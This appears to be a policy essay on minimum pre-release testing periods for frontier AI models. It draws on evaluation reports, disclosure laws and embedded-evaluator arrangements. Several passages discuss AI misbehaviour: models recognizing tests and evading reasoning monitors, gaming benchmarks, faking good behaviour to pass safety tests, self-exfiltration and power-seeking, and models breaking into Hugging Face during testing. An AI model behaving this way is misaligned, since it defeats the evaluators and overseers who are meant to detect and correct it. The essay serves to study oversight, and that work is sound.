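Some testing windows are too short for any team, however skilled. A team with three days can't watch a model work on one task for five, and it can't repeat faulty runs if the first results arrive on the last afternoon. How short is too short depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. One successful attempt is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, and it may come within an hour. Showing that the model can't do it takes much longer, because the evaluator has to rule out bad prompts, low token limits and refusals as causes of its failures.

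SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a useful result that came fairly quickly. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's new flagship model on Monday 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test on evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

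SecureBio could establish that refusals were missing by sending requests and reading the answers. Release decisions mostly depend on claims about what a model can't or won't do, which take longer to support, so those claims have no good basis below a certain amount of testing.

### Whether one number can fit most models

A single number works better for days than for tokens, because token needs vary far more between tests. In the earlier worked schedule, a prepared team testing a familiar model needed six business days to produce its report, while a team facing a new kind of model needed 23. Those figures are invented, but a roughly fourfold range seems plausible. Scores on medical conversations levelled off within 16,000 tokens per run, while scores on cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million, more than 3,000 times as many. Any single token limit would be far too high for some tests or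 far too low for others.

For some risks, nobody knows what adequate testing would involve or how long it would take. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure a powerful AI system's tendency to work against human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

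This objection is serious for any number that regulators present as enough testing for loss-of-control risk, but less damaging to a lower bound. A regulator can know that three working days are too few for a new flagship model without knowing whether the right figure is 15 or 150. Drug regulators were in a similar position when they settled, largely by judgment, on 100 patients for a year.

The premise that a crude minimum is better than none is therefore roughly true for testing days, if the number is modest and the rule makes some allowance for familiar models. It is false for tokens unless the rule sets a different number for each kind of test.

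### What 20 business days would have changed

Chen's list and SecureBio's report give lengths, or dates that limit them, for 15 testing windows across 11 releases, from o1-preview (September 2024) to GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026). The count treats each evaluator's window separately and includes a one-week window that CAISI, the US government's testing center, had with Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how many of the 15 would have fallen short of different minimums.

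| Minimum | Windows that would have fallen short |
|---|---|
| 5 business days | At least 1, perhaps a few more |
| 10 business days | 11 or 12 |
| 20 business days | 14 or 15 |

The uncertainty comes from vague durations such as "less than a week" and from different ways of counting. Only METR's testing window with GPT-5 could have met the EU's figure of 20 business days, and only if counted from its first checkpoint to the day before release. METR had shared its preliminary results by the 17th business day. The median window was about five business days, a quarter of the EU's figure.

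These numbers may overstate how common short windows are. The count leaves out xAI's Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which the Future of Life Institute recorded longer access. Grok-4 would meet the minimum, and Gemini 2.5 Pro might. The count also leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google says outside testers had for "a number of weeks". None of these companies' evaluators has published dates that would confirm how long they had access.

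A binding minimum of 20 business days would have required developers to launch later or give evaluators access sooner in nearly every documented case, while a minimum of five would have required this in hardly any. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had 14 US business days between first access and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A 20-day minimum counted from first access would have delayed the launch by about a week. If the count had restarted on 6 November, when SecureBio received updated launch-candidate configurations, the twentieth business day would have been 7 December. However, the underlying checkpoint was the same throughout, so the count would not have restarted under a rule that let evaluators recheck narrow safeguard fixes.

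A recommended number has had much less effect. Eleven of the 15 testing windows are for models released after the EU published its 20-day figure in July 2025, and ten of those fell short by any count. The three-week window for GPT-6.2 Astra is longer than most, but one case is weak evidence of a trend.

Evaluators are also in a weak position to insist on more time. Companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as one interviewee said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). With a legal minimum, evaluators would not have to demand more time themselves, and a regulator could check the dates without asking them to criticize the company that gave them access. This is probably the best argument for a fixed number, and it applies even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

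### Whether everyone would stop at the minimum

A developer that now gives evaluators six weeks might treat a rule of 20 business days as permission to give them four. There is little direct evidence on whether AI developers would do this. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into box-ticking, but they did not measure whether it does.

The danger of a minimum depends on how it compares with current practice. If every developer in the documented record had moved to exactly 20 business days, at least 14 of the 15 testing windows would have become longer. If they had all moved to five business days, the windows of roughly three weeks for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have shrunk by about two-thirds, and few others would have become longer. A very low minimum could therefore do more harm than good, even though it seems cautious.

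A minimum of 20 days could become harmful if models start working unsupervised for weeks at a time. That much testing may then be too little, and a developer could cite the rule as proof that it had done enough. A legislature could reduce this risk by keeping a general duty to test adequately, as the EU does, alongside the minimum. Evaluators could then use plateau or attacker-matching rules, or calculate the number of runs from the safety claim, to show that a particular model needed more testing.

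### Equal days, and equal quality

METR had five business days with o1-preview, and at the end it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. SecureBio also had five business days before it delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, and that early work apparently led to a safeguard being repaired before launch.

Much of the difference comes from the questions the two groups asked. METR wanted to know how much the model might achieve with better tools and prompts, while SecureBio could make a set of requests and see whether the model refused them. SecureBio also had benchmarks it had used on earlier OpenAI models. Both evaluations would have met a five-day minimum and fallen short of a 20-day one, so neither minimum would have helped a regulator decide which results to rely on.

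The two invented teams from the worked schedule are the opposite case. Both debugged their tests, read their transcripts and repeated doubtful runs, so their reports should be about equally reliable, although the prepared team took six business days and the other took 23. A 20-day minimum is too long for the prepared team and too short for the other. The prepared team's finished report would sit unused for nearly three weeks, which would delay the developer but expose nobody to an untested model. The other team could lose access three days before it finished, and might miss something dangerous. Without any minimum, though, the developer could have closed its access after three days.

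The crude rule is clearly better than none for the team that needs 23 days, but worse for the prepared team. The disadvantage to the prepared team is a good reason to make an exception for familiar models, but a fairly weak reason to have no rule.

### What no amount of testing supplies

SecureBio's finding depended on having access to a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without full production safeguards. Every variant with those safeguards refused the screening-evasion requests throughout the assessment. An evaluator with only those variants could have tested for 20 or even 200 days without discovering that one of the two layers of protection was missing.

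Skill is just as hard to replace with more testing. An evaluator who doesn't realize that a model needs a particular tool will record the same failure in the hundredth run as in the first. Extra days help only if someone on the team can work out why the runs are failing.

More testing can't make an evaluator independent either. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the conflict-of-interest rules in AEF-1, the standard for external evaluators that also mentions 20 business days. According to Bak-Coleman, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't address the use of promised future access to influence current findings. His main example is an invented evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is evaluating and gives it a favorable review. This doesn't show that anyone has behaved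 this way, but evaluators do depend on developers for future access, and they acknowledge that developers influence what they publish. A longer window might slightly increase the problem, since a developer that grants more access has more to withdraw.

The most worrying gap concerns models that recognize tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test, so if the model gets better at hiding such thoughts, they may see fewer warning signs when they need them more.

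A required number of test runs can be much less informative if the model recognizes when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, it has about a 0.2% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If it instead recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 of the 299 runs, on average, can reveal the problem, and its chance of a clean record rises to about 55%. Ten times as many runs would restore the original odds if the model recognized tests at random. If it recognized every test, or every test for dangerous behavior, extra runs would increase confidence in the model without revealing the problem.

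Extra days could still help if evaluators used them to build more realistic tests, like OpenAI's simulated conversations. A minimum gives them time for this but doesn't require it, so they could also comply by spending 20 days on a familiar benchmark.

### Whether release is the right point to require testing

Another objection is that testing before public release comes too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) contrasts AI with cars and toys. Crash tests and checks for choking hazards make sense before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Somebody could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals of its own by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before release does nothing about the risks the company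 has already taken by using the model internally.

METR recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and preferably forecast them before training. It also calls for stronger security, monitoring of internal use, and more openness about unreleased models.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, goes further in *Beware delaying public deployment*. It imagines a company using one model internally to build a more capable one, which then helps build the next. If the internal model has bad goals, it may pass them on to its successors. By the time a model capable of seizing power is ready for release, it may be able to pass the safety tests by faking good behavior, and rivalry between companies or countries will add to the pressure to release it. The group therefore argues that it is more promising to intervene when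 a company decides to use a model for AI research than when it decides to sell it.

On this view, a minimum that applies only to release could make matters worse, because delaying release widens the gap between the models a company has and the models everyone else knows about. Outside researchers have less chance to study the most capable models, the public has less warning of what is coming, and power becomes more concentrated in the company.

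This argument is weaker against a minimum of 20 business days than against an open-ended delay. The minimum adds at most about four weeks to the gap, and nothing if evaluators work while the company prepares the launch. The argument also matters less for misuse by outsiders, who generally get access only at release. The post acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces the short-term risk of misuse, and calls its overall recommendation tentative. METR likewise says that testing before deployment is probably necessary, though not sufficient.

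Most of the objection disappears if the minimum also applies to internal use, as in Wang's proposal. The same testing days could then count toward both internal use and release, unless the model changed in between. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes instead that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Any minimum before release would then automatically come before research use as well. Patel's reasoning for a similar proposal, as AdamYedidia (2026) summarizes it in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, is that public release is risky but much less so than using a model to build its successor, so a company should take the smaller risk first. This seems right for risks of AI systems escaping human control, but less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since keeping that model inside the company may well be safer.

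Testing can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, as Charnock and colleagues recount in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

### Other ways to deal with a rushed release

Suppose a developer wants to launch a new flagship model after giving outside evaluators three working days to test it, as UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares the effects of different rules.

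| Approach | Effect on the launch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum of 20 business days | Delays it by up to 17 business days | The extra days may be idle or spent on the wrong version |
| Minimum that rises with novelty or risk | Delays it if the model counts as new or risky | Someone has to classify the model before the main tests |
| Disclosure of testing effort | No delay, but the public learns about the three days | Works only if somebody reacts |
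| Assurance levels for audits | No delay, but the evidence gets a low grade | Customers and regulators may ignore the grade |
| Evaluators inside the company all year | No automatic delay, but the evaluators already know the model | They may be unable to stop the launch |

Only the first two would give the evaluators more time with this model. The others might improve the evidence or make the next release less rushed.

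### Minimums that rise with novelty or risk

A tiered rule might require five business days of testing for a small update, 20 for a substantially more capable model, and more for a model meant to work alone for weeks. This fits the evidence on testing times much better than a single minimum does. It also follows the EU's exemption for similarly safe models, the AEF-1 wording about "substantially novel" systems, and UK AISI's practice of adding slower tests when quick ones raise concerns.

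Tiers would be hard to assign. A developer in a hurry would argue for a low tier, and at that stage there would be little independent evidence against it. Lifland doubts that governments can avoid contested judgment calls about blocking releases, given the current state of risk assessment. A single minimum for all models would avoid one such dispute, over which tier a model belongs in.

GPT-6.2 Astra also shows that capability alone doesn't determine how much testing a model needs. SecureBio found no distinct jump in its biological capabilities compared with earlier models, so a rule based on capability gains might have put it in a low tier for biological risk. But the most consequential finding was that safeguards had become weaker in one early variant. Regulators would do better to make the longest testing period the default and let a developer use a shorter one only if an evaluator agreed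 that both the model's capabilities and its safeguards were familiar.

### Publishing the amount of testing

A developer could instead remain free to choose how long to test, as long as it published what it did. SecureBio's post is a good model. It gives the dates of first access, preliminary findings, updated configurations and the final report, and describes the variants SecureBio tested. The dates show that SecureBio had only five US business days, counting both end dates, between receiving the launch-candidate configurations and delivering its final report.

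California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before they release a frontier model. The report must cover catastrophic risk assessments, evaluations and the involvement of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave the public exposed to serious risks. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check it.

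This is a reasonable objection to fixing a number in law now, and Cotra's worries about the immature science support it. But disclosure would do little about the rushed release itself. Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 and that Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of it. Readers could see that the evidence was thin, but the launch still went ahead. Disclosure is more likely to affect later releases, by embarrassing developers or by giving regulators the data they need to set a sensible minimum.

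Audits can add some assurance that the disclosures are true. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The audits are annual, so auditors might examine a rushed release many months after it happened.

Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that would tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They recommend that the companies nearest the frontier soon move to the next level, at which auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The levels measure an audit's depth, so 20 days of shallow testing would not earn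 a high one. A low level would not by itself delay a launch, but a regulator or a large customer could require a higher one before accepting a model.

### Evaluators who stay all year

Embedded evaluators who stay all year, with access similar to an employee's, can start examining a model while it is still in training, so they largely avoid the short testing window. When the final checkpoint arrives, they may already have working tests and know how the model tends to behave, and may need to check only what has changed.

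Charnock and colleagues recommend that these assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should explain any refusal. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if the company failed to act. They would accept periodic reviews of flexible length only until continuous work is possible.

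Amodei committed Anthropic to such an arrangement in September 2026, and the work has since begun. OpenAI announced the same month that outside groups could assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms for access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

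If Apollo's six people work full-time for the four months, they will put in roughly 500 evaluator-days, more than 30 times as many as METR spent on its three-week review at Anthropic. That is a substantial improvement on a few days of testing before launch. But the period is fixed, and models that OpenAI trains afterwards will need new arrangements.

The access also has limits. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Even when METR and Redwood Research investigated the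 Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets conditions for embedding evaluators in AI companies but no minimum amount of testing. The signatories want companies to embed several organizations with different expertise, and want evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions address independence and skill, which a minimum number of days does not, but they don't ensure that anyone has enough time with the model a company is about to release.

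In the rushed launch, embedded evaluators would be much better prepared than outside evaluators who first got access three days before it. They could also notice a late change to the model and warn the company's leaders. But if nobody at the company has both the authority and the will to postpone the launch, the warning may not appear until a quarterly report almost three months later. Continuous access also has no obvious first day, so people outside the company could find it harder to tell when a particular version was tested too briefly.

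A minimum could cover this gap by requiring the developer to give its embedded evaluators a fixed number of business days with the near-final version. The evaluators would record how many of those days were usable. If they had followed the model through training, the number could reasonably be lower than 20, because they could begin on the day the checkpoint existed, with tests they had already debugged. The full 20 days would still apply to a developer without embedded evaluators.
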